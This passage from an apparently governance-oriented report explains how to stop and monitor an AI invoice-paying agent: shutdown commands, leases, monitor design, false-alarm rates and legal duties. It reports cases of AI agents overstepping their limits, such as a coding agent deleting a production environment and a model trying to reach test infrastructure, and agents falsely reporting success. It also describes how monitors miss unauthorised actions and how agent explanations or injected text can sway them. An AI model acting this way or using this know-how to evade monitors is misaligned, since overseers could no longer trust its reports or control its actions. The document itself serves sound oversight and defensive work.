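If the software firm uses one sub-agent to read PDFs for all its customers, it should label every task with the customer's name. That way, when the retailer orders a stop, the sub-agent can drop the retailer's tasks and continue the rest. Using a separate sub-agent for each customer would be simpler and probably safer, but would cost somewhat more.

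### Confirming that activity has ceased

Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an agent's work continues despite every usual sign of a successful shutdown. The controller receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the original token and sees the local process exit. But the agent had already placed a message in a durable queue, and a worker elsewhere can still act on it. For the invoice agent, that message might be a payment scheduled for the next morning.

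Researchers have proposed three possible results for a shutdown: the agent's authority can no longer cause anything new, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. A timeout never turns an uncertain result into a success. In their tests, work scheduled before the shutdown still took effect when the system relied on cancellation alone, or withdrew the agent's authority without blocking it at the service that would carry out the work. When the system withdrew the authority and also blocked it at the service, the service refused the late action, even after a restart. The tests were a handful of runs in a simulation that the researchers wrote themselves, so they illustrate the method but don't show how well it would work across real companies.

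After a stop, the software firm's screen should show the clerk "stopping". It should change to "stopped" only when the gate has confirmed that it is refusing payments, the firm has accounted for every queue and sub-agent, and the bank reports no new orders. If the gate does not reply, the screen should show "unconfirmed" and the time the lease expires. Even after that time, a queued order outside the gate could still be active.

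The contract should define what counts as a completed stop and who bears the loss from payments made after the request but before the stop is complete. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the document that sets out the revocation should determine the legal position of anything the agent attempts afterwards. The record of each step then becomes evidence of whether a payment began before the clerk's request, while the request was being delivered, or after the firm had confirmed the stop.

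### Misuse, mistakes and approval by two people

A stop command can itself be used to do harm. A dismissed employee, or a competitor with stolen credentials, could halt the retailer's payments on the day its largest invoices fall due. Someone inside the software firm could stop every customer's agent.

Signatures keep out forged commands, and the unused number and an expiry time stop anyone from recording a genuine command and resending it later. The command should also be sent separately from the text the model reads, because some models obey fake stop requests when they cannot check the sender. A program that acts only on signed commands from the stop service will not shut down because of a forged instruction in an invoice, provided the model cannot halt the program on its own.

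Limiting what each credential can do is the most useful protection against stolen credentials and insiders. The clerk's key should stop only the retailer's agent and should not allow anyone to restart it, read its data or change its instructions. The service should notify several people at the retailer at once, so that a malicious stop lasts minutes instead of a weekend. The retailer should remove a person's authority on the day they leave.

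An attacker can also stop every customer's agent without forging anything, by overloading the stop service so that leases expire before they can be renewed. The firm should run renewals on several independent servers, separate from its public website. It should not extend all leases automatically during an outage, because an attacker who wants an agent to keep running could then cause an outage deliberately.

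One person's approval should be enough to stop a session, an agent or a retailer's account. Requiring a second person's approval would prevent many mistaken stops, but it would also delay the necessary ones. If finding that person takes three minutes, payments stop after 213 seconds instead of 33, and the agent begins about 43 payments instead of 7. Stopping one retailer's invoice agent by mistake usually only means that some suppliers are paid a few hours late.

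When a stop would affect thousands of businesses, it is reasonable to require two approvals before the laboratory halts a model version, as long as a narrower stop takes effect immediately and stays in place while the second person decides. Two approvals are also reasonable before a restart, when there is usually time to think. In a life-threatening emergency, one authorised person should be able to order even the broadest stop, with a review afterwards.

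Giving people authority does not ensure that they use it. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, when a man lay trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes while riders passed a marked stop button that anyone was allowed to press. Hesitation is sometimes reasonable, because stopping an escalator unnecessarily can also injure people. The retailer should name the people who are expected to stop the agent, tell them that they will not be penalised for an honest mistake, and let them practise stopping it.

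### What each company has to build

| Company | Controls to build | Information to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (model provider) | A way to accept signed commands from the software firm and refuse requests by session, customer or model version | Codes for customers and sessions; confirmation of each refusal |
| Software firm (system provider) | The stop button and stop service; a gate in front of every tool; leases; a connection to the laboratory's control | Who may stop which agent; sub-agents and queued work; the log of each stop |
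| Retailer (deployer) | Keys for named staff; a direct route to the bank; an emergency contact at the software firm | Its reason for each stop; payments that need checking before a restart |

The software firm has to do most of the work, because it runs the program and is the only company that deals with both of the others. If the laboratory also hosts the program, it has to provide the gate and the leases too.

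### What providers offer today

Staufer and colleagues reviewed developers' public documentation and corresponded with them, and found a pause or stop function in 20 of the 30 agents they studied as of the end of 2025. Four agents capable of working autonomously had no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the agents of the German company n8n. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. The researchers did not test whether the functions worked, and companies may have added others since.

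Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to one another, are both widely used and include a way to cancel tasks. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 support Model Context Protocol and six support Agent2Agent. Zhu and Wang point out that a cancellation under either protocol is only a request, and that an acknowledgement does not prove that the work has stopped. Treating cancellation as a request is reasonable when a task can no longer be stopped, but a software firm that displays "stopped" after receiving only an acknowledgement may mislead its customers.

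OpenAI and Microsoft supply frameworks in which Khan found these weaknesses. Khan tested only open-source software that runs on the developer's own machine, so the results do not show how well agents stop on the cloud companies' hosted services. Agents may stop more reliably there because one company runs both the program and the stop control, but customers have less opportunity to check.

Newer products put the control outside the agent. NVIDIA's Sentry, a hardware reference design, monitors agents from a part of the system separate from the computer they run on. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. But Sentry would not stop an agent from paying the forged invoice, because that payment went through the approved payment tool and the agent never left its boundary.

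Microsoft has also drafted a code of conduct for the models it develops itself, and in September 2026 it opened a public consultation on it, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). It is meant to guide development from 2027 on, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). But the code doesn't give a retailer a way to shut a model down, and it doesn't cover other companies' models that run on Microsoft's cloud.

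These controls do not yet give the retailer the command it needs, one that passes from its staff through the software firm to the laboratory, halts only the retailer's agent, and returns proof within an agreed time. A common format for such commands would make this much easier, because a software firm that uses several laboratories' models would otherwise need a separate connection to each. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 15 September 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents, according to McEachran's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Until a standard exists, the retailer can ask for a demonstration before signing the contract, in which the software firm stops an agent on a test account, once with the network working and once with the connection to the gate unplugged.

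## How monitoring triggers a shutdown

Monitoring turns a record of what an agent does into a decision to warn someone, limit the agent or stop it. Software should make narrow decisions, such as holding one payment or halting one customer's agent, without waiting for a person, who would take minutes. Broader stops need stronger evidence because harmful sessions are so rare that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. The monitors in use in 2026 also still miss a noticeable share of dangerous actions.

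### What to record

The most useful place to watch an agent is the point where its program turns the model's text into an action. *Operationalising Trust*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's guide to running agents under the AI Act, describes each tool call (the model's proposal to use a tool) as an opportunity to log, verify and steer the agent. For the invoice agent, a complete record would include the following.

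| Record | Invoice example | Who can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | The proposed payment and any reasoning text | Laboratory; software firm, except for hidden reasoning |
| Tool calls | The payment order, with its amount and account number | Software firm |
| Credentials used | Which key the program used, and for which task | Software firm, bank |
| Spending | Totals per hour, per supplier and per new account | Software firm, bank, retailer |
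| Messages between agents | The main agent's instructions to a sub-agent | Software firm |
| Consequences | A supplier's complaint that nobody has paid it | Retailer |

The software firm has to start logging before anything goes wrong. According to a recital in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant information is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of a serious incident. Before carrying out each proposed action, the program should therefore record it in a log the agent cannot edit. The log will also help with any later report to the authorities.

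A monitor can easily mistake an agent's instruction for a user's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks risky actions by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, before they happen. Inside a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. The monitor therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and checks again when the results come back, because the sub-agent may have read malicious text while working.

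### From a record to a score

A simple rule to hold payments to any bank account the supplier has not used before would probably have stopped the forged invoice. Genuine suppliers do change banks, so the clerk would phone the supplier to confirm the change, using the number on file and not the one on the invoice. Another rule could block an account that starts appearing on invoices from two unrelated suppliers. Rules are fast, use few resources and are easy to explain, but they only catch types of fraud that somebody has anticipated.

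Classifiers can catch cases that nobody wrote a rule for. A classifier is a program trained on examples to estimate how likely a text or action is to be harmful. One inexpensive type, a probe, reads the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes text. Only the company that runs the model, the laboratory in the invoice case, can use a probe. A second language model can also monitor the agent by reading and judging its record, but this is slower and costs more.

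Developers often combine the two. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a design for Google's models in which a probe scores everything against two thresholds. Only the uncertain cases between them go to a more expensive language model, so the developers can control the cost by changing the gap between the thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic for blocking jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help.

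What the monitor reads also affects its judgement. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the monitor to allow a bad action. It also removes tool results because an attacker may have planted text in them. Putting both back made the monitor worse at catching unauthorised actions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that wrongly report success, similarly found that language models judging whether an agent had completed its task gave too much weight to the agent's confident closing statement.

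Anthropic's design would need to be changed for the invoice agent. The monitor would receive a general instruction to pay matching invoices, followed by an ordinary payment order, and would probably approve it. To detect the forgery, the monitor would need something to check the account number against, such as a supplier register that the agent cannot change.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the software firm's customers run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second check of every alarm keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones.

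| | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first detector | 9.5 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | About 8.6 | About 10 | 46% |

Despite the first detector's apparent accuracy, more than 99% of its alarms are false because harmless sessions far outnumber harmful ones. If a person needed ten minutes for each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 168 hours. The second check would reduce this to about three hours, but the system would miss about 1.4 harmful sessions instead of 0.5.

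The second check helps only if it can correct the first detector's mistakes. If a corporate takeover changes the bank details of fifty suppliers, two similar classifiers may both wrongly flag all fifty. The second check would be more useful if it had information that the first detector lacked, such as the bank's record of who owns an account.

More careful reasoning about the same information can also filter out false alarms. The first stage of Anthropic's monitor gives a quick yes or no, and it wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reads the same record but reasons step by step. It kept only about one in twenty of those false alarms, but 89% of the true alarms, so the 90% in the example is realistic.

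For this reason, results from a test in which failures are common can be misleading. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a simple detector flagged 10% of runs and found 72% of the false reports of success. Half of its flags were right, which was possible because roughly 7% of all runs contained such a report. With the same error rates, it would catch about seven of the ten harmful sessions in the example, but it would also flag some 54,000 harmless ones.

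Long sessions make false alarms more likely because they give a monitor more opportunities to raise one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a probe that scores sessions continuously, including harmless sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens (short pieces of text). A monitor's false-alarm rate per action is a poor guide to its rate per session. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of actions and its errors are independent, 55% of harmless sessions with 200 checked actions will contain at least one false alarm.

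### Where to set the threshold

A stop is worthwhile if the harm it would probably prevent is greater than the cost it would probably cause. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is right, *H* the harm that a stop would still prevent and *W* the cost of a wrong stop, the firm should stop the agent when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*).

If wrongly stopping the retailer's agent costs €200 in staff time and late fees, and missing a fraud costs €20,000, the threshold for stopping it is about 1%. An alarm from the first detector has a 0.9% chance of being right, which is just below the threshold, while an alarm confirmed by the second check is far above it. If a brief pause costs only €10, the threshold for pausing is 0.05%, so it makes sense to pause the agent on every first alarm and use the second check to decide whether to stop it.

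| Policy for 1,000,000 sessions | Harm prevented | Cost of pauses and wrong stops | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop on every first alarm | €190,000 | €200,000 | −€10,000 |
| Pause on the first alarm, full stop if the second check agrees | €171,000 | About €12,000 | About €159,000 |

The threshold for a full stop depends on the costs of a missed case and a mistaken stop. If a missed case would cost €2 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the firm should stop the agent on the first alarm. If a stop would halt a thousand retailers to prevent one €20,000 fraud, the cost of a mistaken stop rises to €200,000 and the threshold to about 91%.

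*H* covers only the harm that a stop can still prevent, so it falls sharply once the bank has sent the money. The firm cannot assume that a classifier's score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm. It has to compare scores with the outcomes of past cases, and with ten harmful sessions in a million, it will have few harmful cases to learn from.

### Graded responses

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. A sensible arrangement for the invoice agent would use both:

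| Signal | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An unusually large but plausible invoice | Warn the clerk and carry on | Software |
| A new bank account for a known supplier | Hold that payment | Software holds it; the clerk releases it |
| Several held payments within a few minutes | Reduce permissions: the agent can prepare payments but not send them | Software; a person restores them |
| One new account for two unrelated suppliers | Pause all the retailer's payments for review | Software pauses them; the clerk decides |
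| The agent tries to use a key nobody issued to it or to change its own limits | Stop the agent | Software; a person decides on a restart |
| The same fraud at several retailers | Block the fraudster's account for all of them, and consider a wider stop | Software blocks the account; a person at the software firm decides on the rest |

The automatic responses are easy to undo and affect one retailer or one suspicious account. They also need to be fast, since the agent would make 60 more payments in the five minutes a person spent reading an alarm. A person should decide on any wider stop once the narrow block is in place. Nugteren warns that when agents deal with one another, their exchanges may be too fast and numerous for any meaningful human review. Such a system has to rely mainly on automatic limits.

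Claude Code's monitor starts with an even milder response, blocking the action and sending the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the model and requests human input. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the process instead. Anthropic explains that a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, whereas ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical.

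The invoice agent would need different limits. If its monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of payments, it would block about three genuine payments an hour and reach twenty in roughly seven hours, so false blocks alone would stop an all-day session every day. A limit on blocks per hour would work better. Retries are also riskier with payments, because a "safer way" might be a different route to the same fraudulent account.

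Human review can be less safe than automated monitoring. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

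Anthropic was promoting the monitor, and the testers may have cared less than real users would because they were not working on their own projects. But people also approve 97% of these requests in real use. They are more critical of whole plans and reject 39% of them. The clerk is therefore likely to review a few held payments a day more carefully than hundreds of routine requests, especially if each alarm shows the old and new account numbers side by side.

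### How well deployed monitors perform

Monitors have become accurate enough to use on live traffic, but published results vary widely with the type of case. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code are among the most detailed. The complete monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The monitor also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of a company.

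Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the monitor, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Performance also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, so the change did more than fix known examples.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account of an outside test, reports a much worse result. The monitor let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked about 20% of the authorised ones. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so the difficulty was in working out what the user had allowed.

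These results are compatible. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The forged invoice creates a similar problem, because the retailer has authorised paying invoices that match an order. The 81% is therefore a better guide to the software firm's risk than the 5.7%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 kinds of prompt injection, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the monitor switched on. But on average only 0.09% succeeded with the protections switched off, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

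OpenAI has monitored its employees' coding agents on a larger scale. IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, reports that the company checked tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests, and no real session reached the most serious level. Staff reviewed the moderate alerts, which was manageable because there was at most about one per 10,000 sessions.

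The OpenAI monitor caught every case that employees had reported separately, and others they had not. Nobody knows how many it missed, because employees did not report those either. It also checked actions only after they had happened, so with the invoice agent it would find the fraud only after the payment.

Monitors that look for dangerous requests to a model have a longer record. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. At that rate, a million conversations would produce 3,800 extra refusals. That may be tolerable when the user can rephrase a question, but not when each refusal halts a company's payments. Anthropic's 2026 version was harder to defeat and needed less computing power than the three other designs it was compared with.

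For hacking, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* found that a probe cut the estimated rate of successful, unflagged attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%. Of 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, 16 still succeeded unflagged at least once, down from 77. The attacks were recordings, so the attacker could not adapt to the probe, and a determined attacker who could adapt would probably succeed more often.

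Future models may be harder to monitor. Monitors commonly review an agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. On 2 December 2026, the UK's AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that finding, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A monitor may not work as well after a company replaces its agent's model, so the company should repeat its tests each time.

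It should also keep ordinary security controls. AISI reports that in one of its own tests, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach the test infrastructure. Rules about credentials, network connections and spending do not depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, so this trend should affect them less.

### Who notices what, and how they can warn each other

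The laboratory can detect patterns across customers. If a fraudster sends forged invoices to forty retailers whose agents run on the same model, each retailer has only one odd payment, while the laboratory's servers produce forty proposals to pay the same new account. The laboratory will find this pattern only if it looks for it. Even then, it may not know whether the pattern indicates fraud, because payments to a factoring company, which collects debts for many suppliers, would look similar.

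The retailer still learns of the consequences first, and the software firm can compare only its own customers.

Nugteren notes that providers have no mechanism for sharing findings when the harm involves several systems. Finding the cause is difficult even with full access to the logs. In a 2025 study that Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. It is therefore better to stop first and investigate later than to wait until somebody has identified the faulty agent.

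The companies can set up their own warning channel by contract. An alert should give the session or account code, the time, the suspicious action, and the sender's confidence and recommended response. The laboratory would alert the software firm, which would identify and alert the retailer. If the retailer confirmed a fraud, it would tell the firm, which would tell the laboratory. The firm could then search its other customers' payments, and the laboratory could look for the same pattern elsewhere.

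The sender should sign each alert, as with a stop command. The recipient can then respond automatically with a narrow measure, such as a hold on payments to one account. Alerts should go to a person on duty and to the stop service, not to an inbox that the agent reads. Retailers should also report false alarms so that the firm can adjust its thresholds.

### Privacy and no-retention contracts

Thorough monitoring requires records that companies may not want to keep or share. Invoices, for example, contain names and bank details, and Nannini and colleagues note that EU data protection law applies to the supplier and employee data such agents handle. The software firm therefore needs a reason for logging the data, a limit on who can read the logs and a date for deleting them.

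Some business customers sign no-retention contracts, under which the laboratory deletes their requests and the model's answers after processing them. The laboratory can still score a request while the model is working on it, and can refuse it or send an alert immediately. But it cannot search old requests for the fraudster's account number after the clerk discovers the forgery. It also cannot connect ten sessions that each looked harmless. The software firm's logs may then be the only full record.

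As a compromise, a contract could let the laboratory keep the scores, times and customer codes without the text, or keep the text only for sessions that its monitor flags. Under the second option, with the first detector in the example, the laboratory would still retain the text of about 1,000 harmless sessions in every million, and customers should know that before they agree.

Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic monitor. For privacy reasons, it used only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. Companies with the most sensitive systems are probably the least likely to agree, so the figures may not apply to them. Users also chose which mode to work in, and may have chosen differently for risky tasks.

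### What the Code and the AI Act require

Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to carry out "appropriate post-market monitoring", which means collecting and analysing information about a model after its release. The main purpose is to find out whether a systemic risk might have become unacceptable and whether the signatory must update its report on the model to the AI Office. Signatories must gather information about what the model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has. A signatory that sells its own agent must also monitor the model as part of that agent.

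The measure lists eleven example methods, which signatories must consider but need not use in full. They include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, rewards for finding faults, and logging that protects privacy. One covers things outsiders cannot see, such as a model's hidden reasoning. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, normally including a version with the fewest safeguards. None of this requires signatories to detect a harmful session while it is running.

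Article 72 of the AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems. The software firm is one if its agent scores customers' creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the official text as amended in 2026, the firm must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the firm must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Deployers may supply some of the data. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

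Article 72 does not set a detection time either. Under Recital 155, monitoring should let providers take corrective action "in a timely manner", which could mean seconds or weeks. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so a system making thousands of decisions an hour arguably needs more than a monthly review. The EU did not postpone Article 72, but the article will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

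The argument for real-time detection is stronger under the Code. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, and Measure 5.1 gives monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. Laboratories now screen live traffic for dangerous requests. After an incident in 2026, the UK institute made real-time monitoring a condition for resuming its highest-risk cyber tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A signatory that checked its logs for large-scale hacking only once a month would struggle to show that its monitoring was state of the art.

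For the ordinary invoice agent, however, neither Measure 3.5 nor Article 72 requires anyone to watch for forged invoices. If the retailer wants the software firm to hold suspicious payments within seconds, it has to put that in the contract, along with the signals the firm must monitor and the number of false alarms the retailer will accept.

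## Halting an agent without causing more harm

Stopping the invoice agent abruptly mainly risks losing track of payments already under way. The software firm can avoid most of that risk by shutting the agent down in a fixed sequence of steps, although no sequence will recover money that has already left the account. An agent that patients or passengers depend on needs a substitute in place before anyone switches it off.

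### How machines and process plants stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. According to *Stop Categories* in Universal Robots' manual, category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 stops the robot but leaves the power on. Categories 0 and 1 are suitable in an emergency, while category 2 is only for changing the operating mode, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor. A risk evaluation of the machine must determine the category, according to *stop and emergency stop function* from Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives.

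Cutting the power to a process plant can cause an accident. Perez explains that a running refinery or reactor controls heat, pressure and reactive material, so an abrupt halt can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore follow a written sequence to shut the plant down, with automatic valves and physical containment as further protection.

A system can also become dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and 47 people died. Perez points out that the regulators' response concerned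 how to secure a stopped train.

The three categories carry over to software fairly well:

| Category | Equivalent for an agent | When to use it for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | End the program and revoke its credentials at once | The agent is trying to get around its controls |
| 1 | Block new actions, settle those under way, then end the program and revoke its credentials | Suspected fraud |
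| 2 | Pause the agent, with its program running and its credentials valid | Routine approval of a step |

A category 0 stop can leave it unclear whether the agent's last action was completed. If the program ends after sending a payment order but before storing the bank's reply, the software firm will not know whether the bank paid the supplier. A category 2 stop avoids this problem, but a fault or an impatient colleague could restart the agent with all its powers.

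### Does an agent have a safe state?

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system should be able to halt in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this expectation naive for agents, for two reasons. First, a kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody has foreseen those events, which is often impossible when an agent operates in new situations. Second, a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has done something irreversible. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) gives placing orders and executing transactions as examples of irreversible actions.

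The first reason applies only to automatic triggers. It doesn't apply to a stop button, which a clerk can press for a reason nobody foresaw, or to a lease, which expires without any trigger. The second reason is more serious, and how serious depends on what the agent does.

Suppose an agent is moving the retailer's 10,000 supplier records to a new database, and somebody stops it after 6,000. If the old database stays in use until every record has been moved and checked, stopping the agent at any moment leaves a working system. If the agent deletes each old record as it goes, only a backup can restore the old database. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, which caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Stopping Kiro after the deletion would not have restored the environment.

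A sent payment is different, because an invoice agent that halts after paying a fraudster does no further harm but doesn't get the money back. The retailer can ask its bank to recall the payment, but may get nothing if the fraudster has already emptied the account. Here the objection confuses halting without further harm with undoing the harm already done. The invoice agent can almost always halt without further harm, but it can only sometimes undo a payment. Article 14's stop function concerns halting. The article also mentions reversing a system's output, but as an alternative to disregarding or overriding it.

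An agent is hardest to stop safely when its absence is itself dangerous. Suppose a hospital agent reads patients' monitors and calls a nurse when someone deteriorates. Stopping it leaves patients unwatched, so a safe state also requires a fallback on the ward, either the ordinary threshold alarms or a nurse watching the screens. Staff should therefore start the fallback before stopping the agent. If the agent can also change drug doses and begins to do so wrongly, staff should block that function at once and leave the monitoring on until a nurse takes over.

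Whether an agent has a safe state to stop in is largely a design decision, so the objection does not hold for all agents. It does hold for effects an agent has already had, which stopping it cannot undo, and for agents that provide a continuous service with no backup.

### Creating a safe state in advance

Limits help even if nobody understands the fault. Hemingway retells an account of a research system with four agents, two of which passed messages to each other in a loop. The system ran for eleven days and cost $47,000, while every health check showed it working normally. A spending limit would have ended the loop much earlier. For the invoice agent, a daily limit on payments to accounts it has never paid before would cap the loss from almost any forgery.

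Another method is to delay the point at which an action becomes final. Perez proposes that the law require this for actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, except where waiting would be dangerous. For example, a transfer would be held before settlement, a deletion would stay recoverable, or a message would be held before release. Invoices suit this method well because most are not due for weeks. But the clerk learns of the forgery only when the real supplier complains, perhaps a month later, so a 24-hour hold would just delay the payment to the fraudster by a day unless somebody used the time to check the new account number against the one on file.

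Developers can also replace irreversible steps with reversible ones. An agent can mark a record as deleted and leave the actual deletion to a weekly job, or prepare a batch of payments for a clerk to release.

The last safeguard is a human fallback. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should be required to maintain a defined minimum service when an AI system stops, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. Agents that control physical equipment should have a marked manual stop that anyone present can use. For the retailer, the minimum service might be having the clerk pay the ten most urgent suppliers by hand. This works only if the clerk has a bank login and a list of due invoices that do not depend on the agent.

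These measures make an agent slower and less autonomous, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the burden of oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent at all. Sometimes an agent should not be used. A hospital that cannot staff the fallback for its monitoring agent cannot safely stop the agent, so it should not depend on it.

### A shutdown sequence for the invoice agent

None of the forty governance instruments that Perez surveyed specifies the order in which to carry out a stop. For the invoice agent, the following order would work:

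1. Block new actions. The gate in front of the bank refuses further payment orders, and the software firm freezes the queue and prevents new sub-agents from starting.
2. Settle or cancel the actions under way, which will usually be about four payments. The gate discards any it has not sent, asks the bank to cancel those it still can, and waits up to a minute for final replies about the rest.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials for the bank, the email account and the order database, even if some replies are missing.
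4. Freeze the memory and logs. The firm makes read-only copies of the agent's memory, open sessions and queues, and only then ends the program.
5. List the external effects: payments, emails, changed records and any action whose outcome is unknown.
6. Reverse what can be reversed, starting with whatever is most urgent.
7. Confirm that the bank is receiving no new orders and that no copy of the program is running, and give the clerk a list of everything unresolved.

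The first four steps should take about two minutes. The others may take days.

This is a category 1 stop, and it relies on the gate. If the gate does not confirm within a few seconds that it is refusing payments, the firm should revoke the credentials first, even though this leaves more uncertain payments to trace. The same consequence follows if a clerk has already blocked the credential at the bank.

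Revoking an agent's credential may not stop payments already under way. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes services that check authority when they accept a request from those that check when they carry it out. If a bank checks only on acceptance, the orders it has accepted will still go through. A software firm whose agent makes payments should find out, before an emergency, when its bank checks authority.

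Once the agent has lost its permissions, someone also needs permission to clean up what it did. *Agent libOS*, a 2026 design for controlling what agents may do, treats any reversal as a separately authorised operation. In the invoice case, the firm could keep a recovery credential, which the agent should never hold, for reading payment orders and requesting cancellations but not for making payments.

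### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Suppose the bank's reply to one of the four payments never arrives. Resending the order might pay the supplier twice, and dropping it might leave the supplier unpaid.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the program attaches to every attempt at the same payment. The bank carries out the first attempt and answers later ones without paying again. However, Zhu and colleagues point out that keys expire. If the bank stores them for 24 hours and the retailer stops the agent on Friday and restarts it on Monday, a retry could cause a second payment.

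Checking the account is not conclusive either, because the list of payments may be out of date and the first order may still be in transit. Without a valid key, the firm can safely try again only if the payment is still missing after the bank's guaranteed cutoff for the original order to take effect.

Simulated tests support using fixed rules, rather than the agent itself, to deal with its unfinished work, with a person ready for cases the rules cannot settle. Zhu and colleagues tested two language models on recovery tasks, 58 cases in all, with a filter that blocked unsafe actions. Given only the available evidence, the models reached a certified completion in 9 cases. When they also received a planning program's advice on the next step, they did so in 30. In a separate set of 37 tasks without a language model, the planning program completed 28, and so did three simpler methods. The two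 sets of tasks are not directly comparable, and the programs had advance information about which faults were possible, which a real firm would not have.

### Reversing what the agent did

A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one. It does not erase the original: a refund leaves two entries in the account. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the method to an older database technique called a saga, which divides a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an operation that can undo its effects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes attaching such an instruction to every action with outside effects, so that the means of reversal is on record before the agent acts. For the forged invoice, the pairs might look like this:

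| Agent's action, in order | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Saved the fraudster's account number | Restore the old number | Nothing, if no other program copied it |
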